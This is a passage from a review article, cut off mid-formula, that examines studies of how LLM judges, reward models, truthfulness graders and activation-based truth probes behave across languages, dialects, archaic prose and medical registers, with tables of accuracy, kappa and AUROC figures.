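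Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing. The amount of web text in each language doesn't fully explain this order, since the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. Similarity to English may also help. The accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in maths and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics.

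A much smaller test found a similar drop in Swahili. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers by changing numbers, dropping sentences and making similar edits, then asked Qwen2.5-7B to pick the undamaged version. The model was right 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. When the two answers swapped places, its verdict stayed the same 48% of the time in Swahili, compared with 63% in English. With only ten original answers per language, the smaller differences mean little. One of the edits removes capitalized words, which can't work the same way in Hindi or Arabic because their scripts have no capital letters.

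### English, Chinese and a mixture

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested four more recent judges on the 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark for judging which of two answers better follows an instruction. Each item came in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Every judge compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which counts as wrong in the table.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in the mixture | Verdicts changed by translation into Chinese | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers' order, in English |
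|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Translation into Chinese changed 11% to 14% of the verdicts, and swapping the order of two English answers changed about as many. Translation, however, more often made a verdict worse. For GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Mixing the languages also made the judges more sensitive to order. On average, swapping the answers changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% when the languages were mixed.

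All of these accuracy losses are statistically significant in Yin's tests, but the tests treat the two orders of each item as independent evidence, so the p-values are somewhat too low. DeepSeek's 3-point loss in Chinese (p = 0.01) is the least secure. The translations are a bigger concern. GPT-4.1 Mini made them and was instructed to preserve every error, but no bilingual reader checked whether it had. If a translation obscured the error in the worse answer, the two answers would really be harder to tell apart. An automatic check flagged 19 suspicious items, and removing them barely changed the results, but the check covered only missing text, large changes in length and altered numbers.

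### An English answer against one in another language

When the two answers are in different languages, the language bonuses no longer cancel out. *Fairness or Fluency?* pairs an English answer with one in another language and measures the judge's preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the English answer is wrong.

A judge with no language preference would score about zero. When the question was in English, most judges scored above zero in most languages, favouring English answers even though the prompt told them to disregard the language of the answers. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, which was trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the language of the question. Prometheus 2, which lacks that multilingual training, favoured English for some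 languages and the language of the question for others.

How much harm such a preference does depends on what the judge knows. Suppose a judge recognizes the correct answer to a share k of the questions and otherwise chooses the English answer with probability p. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)p when the English answer is correct and k + (1 − k)(1 − p) when it is wrong. The measured preference is therefore

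(1 − k)(2p − 1).

If the judge always defaults to English when it can't determine the answer (p = 1), the preference for English is 10 points when it can determine 90% of the answers and 50 points when it can determine half. In this simple model, the default distorts scores most on hard questions and in languages the judge handles poorly.

In these mixed pairs, the answer's language influenced verdicts more than the question's did. *Fairness or Fluency?* reports the same for pairs in a single language, but that result is less certain because the printed formulas for that experiment swap the two effects.

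Yin found no preference for English. When the four judges compared a correct English answer with its Chinese translation, they declared a tie 82% to 98% of the time. In the remaining cases, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

### Why the two methods can disagree

The choice of judges doesn't explain the disagreement, because Aya Expanse 32B shows both patterns. When it scored answers separately for Zhou and colleagues, it gave Hindi answers an average of 4.32 and English answers 3.84. But in the side-by-side test, which included Hindi, it almost always favoured English.

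One likely reason is that a judge scoring a single answer uses a scale that varies with the language. Zhou and colleagues compare this to restaurant ratings, where a 3.5 is excellent on the Japanese site Tabelog but a 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States. A judge given only a Hindi answer may apply a lower standard. When scoring it next to an English answer, the judge has to apply one standard to both, so the Hindi answer loses that advantage.

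The judge may then favour English because it must choose one answer even when it can't identify the correct one. It could pick the answer it can interpret better, or the one that looks more like the good answers in its training data. Yin's judges could declare a tie, and both versions were correct, so they had little need to choose on either basis. This would explain why the preference for English disappeared, although Yin tested only Chinese, a language these judges handle well.

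The quality of the answers matters too. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites four studies in which judges scored answers separately and gave lower scores in low-resource languages, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. According to Mehrabi and colleagues, one of the four, by Fu and Liu (2025), used good reference answers, whereas Zhou's team used the worse answer in each pair. A grader that reads a language poorly might give nearly everything a middling score. If it scores a good answer 4.8 and a bad one 2.0 in English, it might score them 4.2 and 2.6 in the other language. It would then look harsh in a study of good answers and generous in a study of bad ones, in both cases because it is worse at telling them apart in that language. This is a conjecture, but it fits the narrower spread of scores that Zhou's team found outside English.

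### Graders trained to judge truth

Most of this evidence concerns general quality. An earlier grader, built for TruthfulQA, was trained specifically to judge whether answers were true. TruthfulQA is a 2022 benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and its grader was a version of GPT-3 trained only in English.

*Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to nine languages. GPT-4 translated the questions and reference answers. Native speakers judged 96.4% of the translations accurate, and the team corrected the rest. The grader, MM-Judge, consisted of two small Mistral models, one trained to judge whether an answer was true and the other whether it was informative. It gave GPT-4 a combined score between 67.9% and 72.5% in eight of the languages and 56.5% in Thai. GPT-4 wrote new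 answers in each language, so its Thai answers may have been worse, or the grader may have misjudged them.

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, separated these possibilities better by having people judge the answers too. Professional translators put TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Four models answered 100 of the questions in English and each of these languages, and people marked all 400 answers in each language as truthful or not. The table shows how closely the trained graders agreed with these human judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

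| Grader | Languages in its training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All five | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All five | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Basque is unrelated to the other four languages and has the least text online. The Llama 2 grader, trained only on English examples, was nearly useless on Basque answers. Its kappa of 0.20 means it agreed with people on roughly 60% of answers, when chance would give about 50%. Using a newer starting model and machine-translated training examples removed most of the problem. The best grader agreed with people on roughly 88% of answers in English and 80% in Basque. The remaining gap is probably real, since the difference in kappa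 is about two and a half times its standard error.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether the best grader was more generous in some languages. A rough check is to compare the share of answers it accepted with the share that people called truthful, averaged over the same four models.

| Language | Truthful according to people | Truthful according to the grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.8% | 67.6% | 6.8 points |
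| Spanish | 65.5% | 69.9% | 4.4 points |
| Catalan | 63.5% | 67.9% | 4.4 points |
| Galician | 60.3% | 67.1% | 6.9 points |
| Basque | 49.5% | 55.1% | 5.6 points |

On average, the grader was more lenient than people by a similar amount in every language, and it was no more lenient in Basque than in English. There is no sign of the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. The check is crude because people judged 100 questions and the grader judged all 817, so it could miss a difference of several points between languages. The gap between the grader and people also varied with the model that wrote the answers. In Basque, the grader's figure was 13 points above people's for Llama 3 8B, but 6 points below for the base version of Llama 3 70B.

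Truthfulness scores can also vary between languages even when the grader makes no mistakes. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. The base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, gave such answers more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English. As a result, their average truthfulness was 54.1% in Galician and 46.3% in English, although they had no more factual knowledge in Galician.

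Like MM-Judge's scores, these results come from different answers in each language, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) is stricter because models judge the same 1,500 claims in every language. The claims follow templates such as "The official language of S is O", and the false version changes only O. Two thirds of the claims concern official languages, shared borders or twin cities, so they cover a narrow range of facts.

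So far, trained truthfulness graders seem less prone than general-quality graders to score a whole language too high or too low. That comparison is indirect, because none of these studies gave the same texts to both kinds of grader, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested only one language that differs greatly from English and Spanish. However, the best trained grader was less reliable at telling true from false in Basque, and some general judges could barely separate right from wrong exam answers in Yoruba and Swahili. An answer key probably helps, since Datta and Baitalik's judge had one and made almost no errors on easy questions in Hindi and Bengali.

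## Archaic and literary prose

No study seems to have tested whether truthfulness graders judge the same claim differently in modern and archaic wording. This gap includes Early Modern English (the English of Shakespeare and the King James Bible, with words such as "doth" and "hath"), Victorian prose, verse, and classical forms of other languages. The evidence that follows is therefore indirect.

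### The nearest tests

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open model from 2024, answer TruthfulQA questions in the style of Shakespeare or, in Chinese, of the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They imposed the style by adjusting the model's activations as it generated each answer. They then had an LLM, instructed to ignore style, judge whether each answer was true.

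The judge called 42% of the Shakespearean answers true when Shen and colleagues used their own steering method, and between 14% and 35% when they used five other methods. They conclude that steering a model towards a style makes its answers less truthful, but the figures would also be low if the judge misread Shakespearean English. One answer they count as untruthful, about whether birds can do sums, begins "N neth erst been documented that fowls". This garbled opening looks like an attempt at "never before been documented", which would make the answer true.

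Archaic wording can't fully explain the truth scores. A style classifier recognized only 39% of one method's answers as Shakespearean, yet that method's truth score was 31%, lower than the scores of two methods whose answers almost all passed as Shakespearean. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 72 questions, in which the gap between 42% and 35% would be five answers. Translating the answers into modern English and regrading them would show how many of the errors are the judge's.

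A more recent judge did well on genuine period prose. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write like someone from the years 1831 to 1930, and takes nearly all its correct answers from texts of the time. For 520 of the 866 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares a model's answer with a correct one, without labels, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In trials with known answers, it failed to reject 2.7% of wrong answers, and the team estimates that it wrongly rejects 4.2% of correct ones.

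Those rates make the judge look somewhat better than it is. The team used a different scoring method for any question on which the judge failed to reject wrong answers more than a quarter of the time. This may explain why 73 of the 593 questions that don't call for free composition are missing from the 520. The correct answers are also real period prose, while many of the wrong ones come from present-day language models, so the judge could sometimes choose by style alone. The judge also rates accuracy "in the specified historical context", so a belief that was standard in 1880 can count as correct.

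### What models can read

Current models rarely have trouble with old spelling. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had models modernize the spelling of 7,489 words and punctuation marks from English texts of 1500 to 1650, for example "fallynge" to "falling". Most models scored above 97%. gpt-oss-120b scored 32.35% because it filled the answer field with labels such as "normalization" instead of words, and sometimes gave the expected spelling only in its explanation.

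The high scores are less impressive than they look. A program that copied its input would score 74%, because 5,548 of the items needed no change. The task also keeps old grammar and vocabulary ("hath" stays "hath"), so it tests spelling rather than understanding.

Another of the team's tasks depends more on meaning. Models had to work out from context whether the Middle English spelling "loues" meant "loaves" or "loves". All except gpt-oss-120b scored above 95%, and the best scored above 99%, matching a professor in the field. The gap between models was much wider in Old English, where they had to decide whether an ambiguous noun was singular or plural. The best scored about 98% and the small model Qwen3.8-27B only 61%.

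A judge's strength also matters when it checks translations from a classical language. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had LLMs rate English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, without a human translation for comparison. The 10% of translations they rated riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors, which had been identified by another group of LLMs that did see a human translation. Judges no stronger than the models that translated the texts did clearly worse. A frontier judge that misjudges a Shakespearean claim has therefore probably understood the words, but a small judge may not have.

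### Recognizing period prose

Some automated judges rate how well a text fits its period, not whether it is true. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained a classifier to estimate when a passage was first published. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on books from 1905 to 1914. The classifier's estimates for the fine-tuned model's imitations had almost the same distribution as those for real passages. Its estimates for imitations by GPT-4o, which was given only instructions and examples, peaked in the twenty-first century.

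People did better, but by less than that contrast suggests. Given four answers to a question, expert readers picked the genuine one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. Guessing would give 25% for each. The classifier was not tested on this task, since it only estimated dates.

For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues trained one classifier to date prose and another to separate authentic prose from imitations, which it does with 88% accuracy. They trained them because neither people nor general-purpose LLMs are trained to make such judgments. A general-purpose grader may therefore react to period style that it can't reliably identify.

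### Three predictions

There are at least three plausible ways for archaic wording to change a truthfulness score.

| Prediction | Effect on scores | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording lowers scores | True and false claims both fall | Modern text with equally high perplexity causes the same fall |
| Uncertainty raises scores | False claims rise, and true ones may too | The rise is largest for judges that understand the old texts least |
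| Old wording changes what the grader takes the text to be | Varies with genre | The effect disappears when the prompt identifies the text as a present-day factual claim |

The first prediction has some support from graders that score a text by its probability. *Chronologic* also tested open models by taking the answer to which they assigned the highest probability. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, Qwen 2.5 72B chose correctly 10.8% of the time, which is below chance. Talkie-1930, a much smaller model trained only on text from before 1931, chose correctly 39.5% of the time. Underwood and colleagues explain that a modern-sounding wrong answer can look more probable than an authentic right one. On knowledge and inference questions, the two models' scores were closer, at 38.0% and 44.0%. But some of the wrong answers are wrong only in style, so a model can choose one without misjudging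 a fact. An LLM judge that reasons before giving a verdict may also behave quite differently.

Under the second, graders would be lenient towards archaic prose, as Zhou and colleagues found for languages with less text on the web. The effect should be weak for Shakespearean English, which is common online, and stronger for Middle English. Uncertainty could also bring the scores of true and false statements closer together. This would fit with *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' internal separation of true from false statements weakens as wording becomes less expected.

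The third is the hardest to predict in detail. A grader might treat "thou" and "hath" as signs of drama or scripture and judge whether the claim is true within the story. Or it might read the text as a statement of what people once believed. *Chronologic* shows that explicit context can change a model's answers. When the researchers paired questions with the wrong historical descriptions, GPT-5.4's score on knowledge and inference fell from 93.1% to 85.9%. Nobody seems to have tested whether old wording alone can affect a grader similarly.

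These effects could also occur together and cancel out in an average score.

### Old words and old beliefs

A sentence can mean different things in archaic and modern English because its words have changed meaning. In the King James Bible, "meat" means food of any kind, so "Apples are a wholesome meat" was true in 1611 but is false in modern English. A grader that rejects the sentence has misinterpreted "meat" but may still have correct information about apples.

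*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on errors of this kind. In one example, a word's classical sense was replaced with its modern one, so that a man "looking very serious" became a man "looking very colorful". The paper concludes that only one of 13 metric versions reliably detects such errors. That is probably too harsh, because the score changes were standardized, so zero means an average penalty rather than none. GEMBA-DA, a prompted GPT model, gave these errors a standardized penalty of −0.10, compared with about −0.7 for harmless edits and 0.80 for wrong words, such as "pigeon" for "crow". It therefore penalized the modern senses more than harmless edits, but much less than plainly wrong words.

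Even a careful paraphrase can change a claim. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 textbook's "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke" with a modern model's statement that the heart's contraction and relaxation is the "primary driver" of blood flow. "The real cause" allows only one cause, while "primary driver" leaves room for others, so a grader could reasonably score the two statements differently.

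Genuine old texts also contain many claims that were accepted then but are false now. The 1905–1914 passages that Underwood and colleagues collected include encyclopedia entries on Alsace, then a German territory, and on beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus rather than poor nutrition. A grader that marks such passages down is right about the present-day facts. Researchers comparing old books with modern ones could easily mistake the lower grades for a bias against old prose, so each truth label needs a date.

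Existing collections of paired texts have these problems too. *Shakespearizing Modern Language Using Copy-Enriched Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes a well-known set that matches lines from Shakespeare's plays with simplified explanations for high-school students. The explanations differ from the plays in purpose as well as period, and a line of dialogue is rarely a factual claim.

### A test that would settle it

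A direct test would put both true and false claims in each wording, using only claims that had the same truth value in both periods. In the invented example below, the third row uses typos to control for unfamiliar wording.

| Wording | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | The spider, as you may see, has eight legs. | The spider, as you may see, has six legs. |
| Archaic | The spider, as thou mayest see, hath eight legs. | The spider, as thou mayest see, hath six legs. |
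| Modern with typos | The spider, as yuo amy see, hsa eight legs. | The spider, as yuo amy see, hsa six legs. |

People in 1600 could count a spider's legs, and none of the words in the sentence has changed its meaning since then. The true and false versions differ only in the number, which a program can check. The archaic and misspelled versions each change three words.

All the sentences also have nine words, because an effect of length can easily be mistaken for an effect of register. In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a small model to reason in Classical Chinese, which is very compact. Under a tight length limit, its score on exam questions rose from 11.4% to 52.9%. A version trained to reason in concise modern Chinese reached 52.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from brevity.

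Let T and F be the scores of the true and false claims, with m for modern wording and a for archaic. The two kinds of failure are then

score shift = ½[(Tₐ − Tₘ) + (Fₐ − Fₘ)]

loss of discrimination = (Tₘ − Fₘ) − (Tₐ − Fₐ).

Suppose a grader gives true and false claims scores of 0.90 and 0.10 in modern prose, and 0.70 and 0.20 in archaic prose. The average score shifts by only −0.05, but discrimination, the gap between the true and false scores, falls by 0.30. If the changes in the true and false scores are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ, the variance per item is 2σ² for the estimated loss of discrimination and σ²/2 for the score shift. Estimating the loss as precisely as the shift then takes four times as many items.

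A second set of items could test whether the grader treats archaic claims as period beliefs. "The swallow sleepeth all winter beneath the water" is false, but some naturalists believed it into the eighteenth century. Changing "winter" to "summer" gives a false claim that had no such following. If archaic wording raises the score of the winter claim much more than that of the summer claim, the grader is probably judging the winter claim by the beliefs of the period. The test also needs modern versions of both claims, because the summer claim may be easier to reject in any wording.

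If a language model writes the archaic versions, someone has to check how archaic they are. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a usable rule that neither formal vocabulary nor a single old word is enough to make a text Early Modern English. Models can also make text too archaic. Underwood and colleagues found that even recent ones put "thees and thous" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they don't belong. A grader might score real Victorian prose differently from such imitations, so the test should include some sentences by writers of the period, preferably from obscure books that the grader is unlikely to have memorized.

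## What the models represent inside when the wording changes

When a grader misjudges a reworded statement, the language model behind it may no longer separate true statements from false ones internally, or it may still separate them but produce a score that doesn't reflect this. Probes help distinguish these cases because they use the model's activations instead of its answer.

### Training a truth probe

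Mishra and colleagues built their medical probes from 500 exam questions in a collection called MedQA, each paired with its correct answer and one wrong answer. They recorded the activations in every second layer of the model. In Llama 3 8B, each layer gives a list h of 4,096 numbers. Using 400 of the questions, they fitted weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. They then tested the probe on the other 100 questions.

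The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, often called the truth direction. A probe with thousands of weights and only 800 training texts can fit almost any set of labels, so only its results on new questions are evidence of what it has learned. When the team shuffled the labels before training, the average AUROC was 0.488, about the same as guessing.

The researchers compute AUROC by pairing each of the 100 correct answers with each of the 100 wrong ones, which gives 10,000 pairs, and finding the share in which the correct answer scores higher. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Lowering all four scores by 0.1 leaves it at 0.75, so AUROC can measure a loss of discrimination between correct and wrong answers but can't detect a uniform shift in scores.

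### The same facts in four registers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question and answer as textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and internet chat, making 4,000 variants. A question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note. The prompt had to include an example that kept a mistake, because Claude otherwise corrected the wrong answers as it rewrote them.

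The table shows averages for four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Register | Average perplexity | AUROC, probe trained on textbook prose | AUROC, probe trained on that register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Internet chat | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

Changing the register lowered a textbook-trained probe's score by 0.095 on average. As the last column shows, a probe trained on patients' wording does as well on that wording as a textbook-trained probe does on textbook prose. The models therefore separate true from false just as clearly in patients' wording, but along a slightly different direction, which helps explain the drop. On clinical notes, even a probe trained on them reaches only 0.684, so about two thirds of the loss remains. The shorthand may leave out useful words, or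 these small models may read it poorly.

Training on a mixture of all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook registers and lowered the score on textbook prose by at most 0.033. Averaged over all four registers, however, the mixture (0.729) scored about the same as training on patients' wording alone (0.728).

Mishra's team also applied the textbook probe to other exam collections. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exams. They conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to register and more sensitive to the dataset, but their method makes register changes look less harmful by comparison. For each register, they used whichever layer gave the best result on the test texts, while for the other datasets they kept the layer that worked best on textbook prose. With that same layer, AUROC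 fell by 0.160 when the register changed, which is more than on MMLU and about three quarters of the drop on MedMCQA. A developer who has only textbook examples should expect the 0.160 drop.

The register effect doesn't depend on Claude's style alone. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 100 of the questions, the average loss was 0.079. The team also tested the textbook probe on 84 questions that real patients had posted on Reddit. It scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 on Llama 3 8B, close to its results on Claude's imitations of patients. On the two smaller Gemma models it scored only 0.606 and 0.542, and the lower score is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

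### A different cutoff for every register

A probe used as a grader needs a cutoff as well as a good ranking. The next table shows the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy in each register for Llama 3 8B, and the results at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The acceptance rates are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report.

| Register | Best cutoff | Correct answers accepted at 0.5 | Wrong answers accepted at 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cutoff |
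|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.64 | 74% | 26% | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.97 | 51% | 22% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Internet chat | 0.04 | 45% | 19% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Clinical note | 1.00 | 84% | 65% | 59.5% | 65.0% |

Half of the answers in each register are correct, but at a fixed cutoff the probe accepts about 75% of the clinical notes and 32% of the chat answers. Whether it accepts too many or too few clinical notes depends on the model. On Gemma 3 4B, it accepts only 11% of the correct clinical notes and 4% of the wrong ones.

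Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of register alters the scale of the scores but preserves their ranking. They are right about the scale but slightly overstate how well the ranking holds up. The best cutoff raises accuracy by at most 5.5 points, even though the researchers chose it on the test texts themselves. This doesn't recover most of the accuracy lost between textbook prose and the other registers, so the probe has also become worse at separating true statements from false ones. The swing in the best cutoff from 0.04 to 1.00 looks so extreme partly because most of the probe's probabilities lie very close to 0 or 1, where a small change in the activations can move the best cutoff a long way.

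### Why other probes broke

Some researchers consider truth probes fragile. Mishra and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that probes fail to generalize to negated statements, and Haller and colleagues, who found that probes fail under small surface changes, including paraphrases.

A change of register can replace many words without affecting whether a sentence is true, whereas adding "not" reverses its truth and leaves nearly every word in place. A probe trained on affirmative sentences may learn to detect whether a drug and a disease belong together. It will then reject a correct sentence saying that an unrelated drug and disease are not linked. Mishra's probe made this mistake when it gave a probability of 0.000 to the correct answer "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent." Of the 32 highly confident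 errors that the team classified for Llama 3 8B, seven were correct negated statements that the probe had rejected. A probe can therefore handle changes of register fairly well and still fail on negation. Dialects with double negatives could combine the two problems, but this study didn't include a dialect.

The disagreement about paraphrase is partly about what counts as robust. Mishra's team point out that the probe still works on chat and clinical notes, even though these have six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, a much bigger change than a typo makes. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the textbook probe starts only 0.28 above chance. Losing 0.095 removes about a third of that advantage, and losing 0.160 removes more than half. Someone who expected a stable truth direction could reasonably call the probe fragile.

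A probe can also fail on a new dataset because it never measured truth. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked this for an influential set of truth probes by Marks and Tegmark. Garg trained classifiers on the text alone, using short sequences of letters and words, to see what score was possible without the model's activations. On statements that compare two numbers, these classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate, so a high probe score there is very little evidence that the probe measures truth.

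Transfer to a different topic is more convincing evidence. After training on the number comparisons, the text-only classifier scored at chance (49%) on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probe scored 97%. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the text-only classifier scored 50% on negated translation statements, while the probes scored 96% to 99%. Apparently, a probe can handle negation when its training data include it.

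The medical probes in Mishra's study may also rely partly on wording. On 100 MedMCQA items, the textbook probe scored 0.559 when Claude reworded only the questions, but 0.727 when Claude also rewrote the answers. The probe could be picking up differences in how Claude writes correct and wrong answers, which the check with shuffled labels wouldn't reveal. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a surface property of the rewrites affects this comparison. The Reddit test is reassuring for the two larger models because each wrong answer was a minimal edit of the correct one and so differed very little from it in style.

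### Dialect in the hidden states

Yang examined the activations of nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the same reasoning questions in Standard English and African American English. A logistic regression on the activations at the point where the model answers identified the question's dialect with at least 99% accuracy in every model.

The 99% figure shows that information about dialect is still available when the model answers and could influence its verdict. But Garg stresses that a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can decode from it. A classifier that saw only the question's text would probably do well too, because the dialect is plain from the wording.

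The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into word-pieces, may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three. Such differences in how it splits the question are not the main cause of the accuracy gap between dialects on the reasoning questions. Yang removed them by feeding the models single characters in both dialects. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant overall change, and the dialect could still be identified with 86% to 99.6% accuracy. But all nine models had learned from text split in the usual way, so the experiment can't show whether splitting text that way during training causes the gap.

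Yang also examined how training on these texts would change a model. The gradient of a text is the list of weight adjustments that would make the text more predictable to the model. Yang compared gradients by cosine similarity, where 1 means that training on either text would adjust the weights in the same direction.

| Texts compared with a Standard English question | Average gradient similarity |
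|---|---|
| A different question in Standard English | 0.57 |
| The same question with 5% of letters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same question with 15% of letters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same question in African American English | 0.35 |

The matched dialect pairs were on average 2.6 standard deviations less similar than unrelated Standard English questions. The dialect versions were also harder to predict, by about 0.56 nats per word-piece, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

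Yang takes the gradients as a sign that models learn differently from the same content in another dialect. They do, but they may still register the shared content. Each gradient covers every word-piece in the question, so much of it concerns spelling and grammar, which even unrelated Standard English questions have in common. Comparing the gradient for each dialect question with that for an unrelated Standard English question would help isolate the effect of meaning. If matched pairs were more similar than these mismatched ones, the models would be registering the content too. Yang trained no models, so the practical effect of the different gradients is also unknown.

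Similar activations do not guarantee similar accuracy. Among the changes that keep the meaning, African American English produced final-layer activations closest to those for Standard English, yet it caused the largest loss of accuracy, 3.09 points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 for typos and translations. A small difference in activations can evidently reduce accuracy considerably if it affects the part of the representation that determines the answer.

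### Testing the perplexity explanation

If unfamiliar wording changes scores simply because the model finds it unexpected, then a measure of unexpectedness should account for the effects of dialect and language. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is one such measure. For a text made of word-pieces t₁ to t_T that follows a prompt c,

NLL = −Σ log P(tⱼ | c, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁).

If a model gives two word-pieces probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the NLL is 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.00. Perplexity is e^(NLL/T), where T is the number of word-pieces, so here it is e^1.5, or about 4.5. NLL grows with the length of a text, while perplexity is an average over its word-pieces.

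Zhou and colleagues, whose graders gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, compared each language's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) with its average reward. Across the 23 languages, the rank correlation was +0.81 with all four reward models combined and between +0.35 and +0.67 for each model separately. The team used total NLL because the average per word-piece hardly varies between languages. In one Llama-based model, the total was 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the averages were 33.97 and 33.52. Hebrew's total is higher almost entirely because the text is split into more word-pieces, roughly 280 against 107, so the measure is close to a count of word-pieces. The averages are implausibly high. A model that guessed blindly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 word-pieces would average 11.8, so something probably went wrong in the calculation.

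Measures that don't use these probabilities better support a link between uncertainty and higher scores. The team had two LLM judges, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, assess each answer five times and measured how much the assessments differed in meaning. Each judge tended to give higher scores in languages where its assessments varied more, with correlations of +0.68 and +0.65.

Uncertainty didn't fully account for the language effect. Zhou's team predicted each score from NLL alone, then added the answer's language to the formula. Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, and explained up to 19% more of the variation in scores. Within a single language, whether higher NLL went with higher or lower scores could depend on the category. All four reward models tended to give high-NLL answers higher scores in safety, maths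 and code, but three of them tended to give high-NLL answers lower scores in chat.

*Fairness or Fluency?*, by the other Zhou team, tested perplexity in side-by-side comparisons. The researchers measured a judge's preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing each answer. To keep surrounding phrasing from affecting an answer's perplexity, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answer in the judge's style and then counted only the words that carried the answer.

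The judge M-Prometheus 14B tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, meaning less unexpected text. The correlation between relative perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained only about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly when its rival was in Chinese than when both were in English. When predicting preference, adding language to the formula helped most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

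These figures may overstate the separate role of language. The team acknowledges that its perplexity measurements are noisy, and that noise causes part of perplexity's effect to be attributed to language. The team also averaged perplexity per word-piece, and this kind of average barely differed between languages in the other Zhou team's data. If Yoruba is split into many small pieces, its perplexity may understate how unfamiliar it is to the judge, which would also make language seem to matter more than it does.

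### Why unfamiliar text can score higher or lower

A grader that reads a text poorly may drift towards a middling score, which looks harsh for good answers and generous for poor ones. As a formula, its score for a single answer is

s = w·q + (1 − w)·m,

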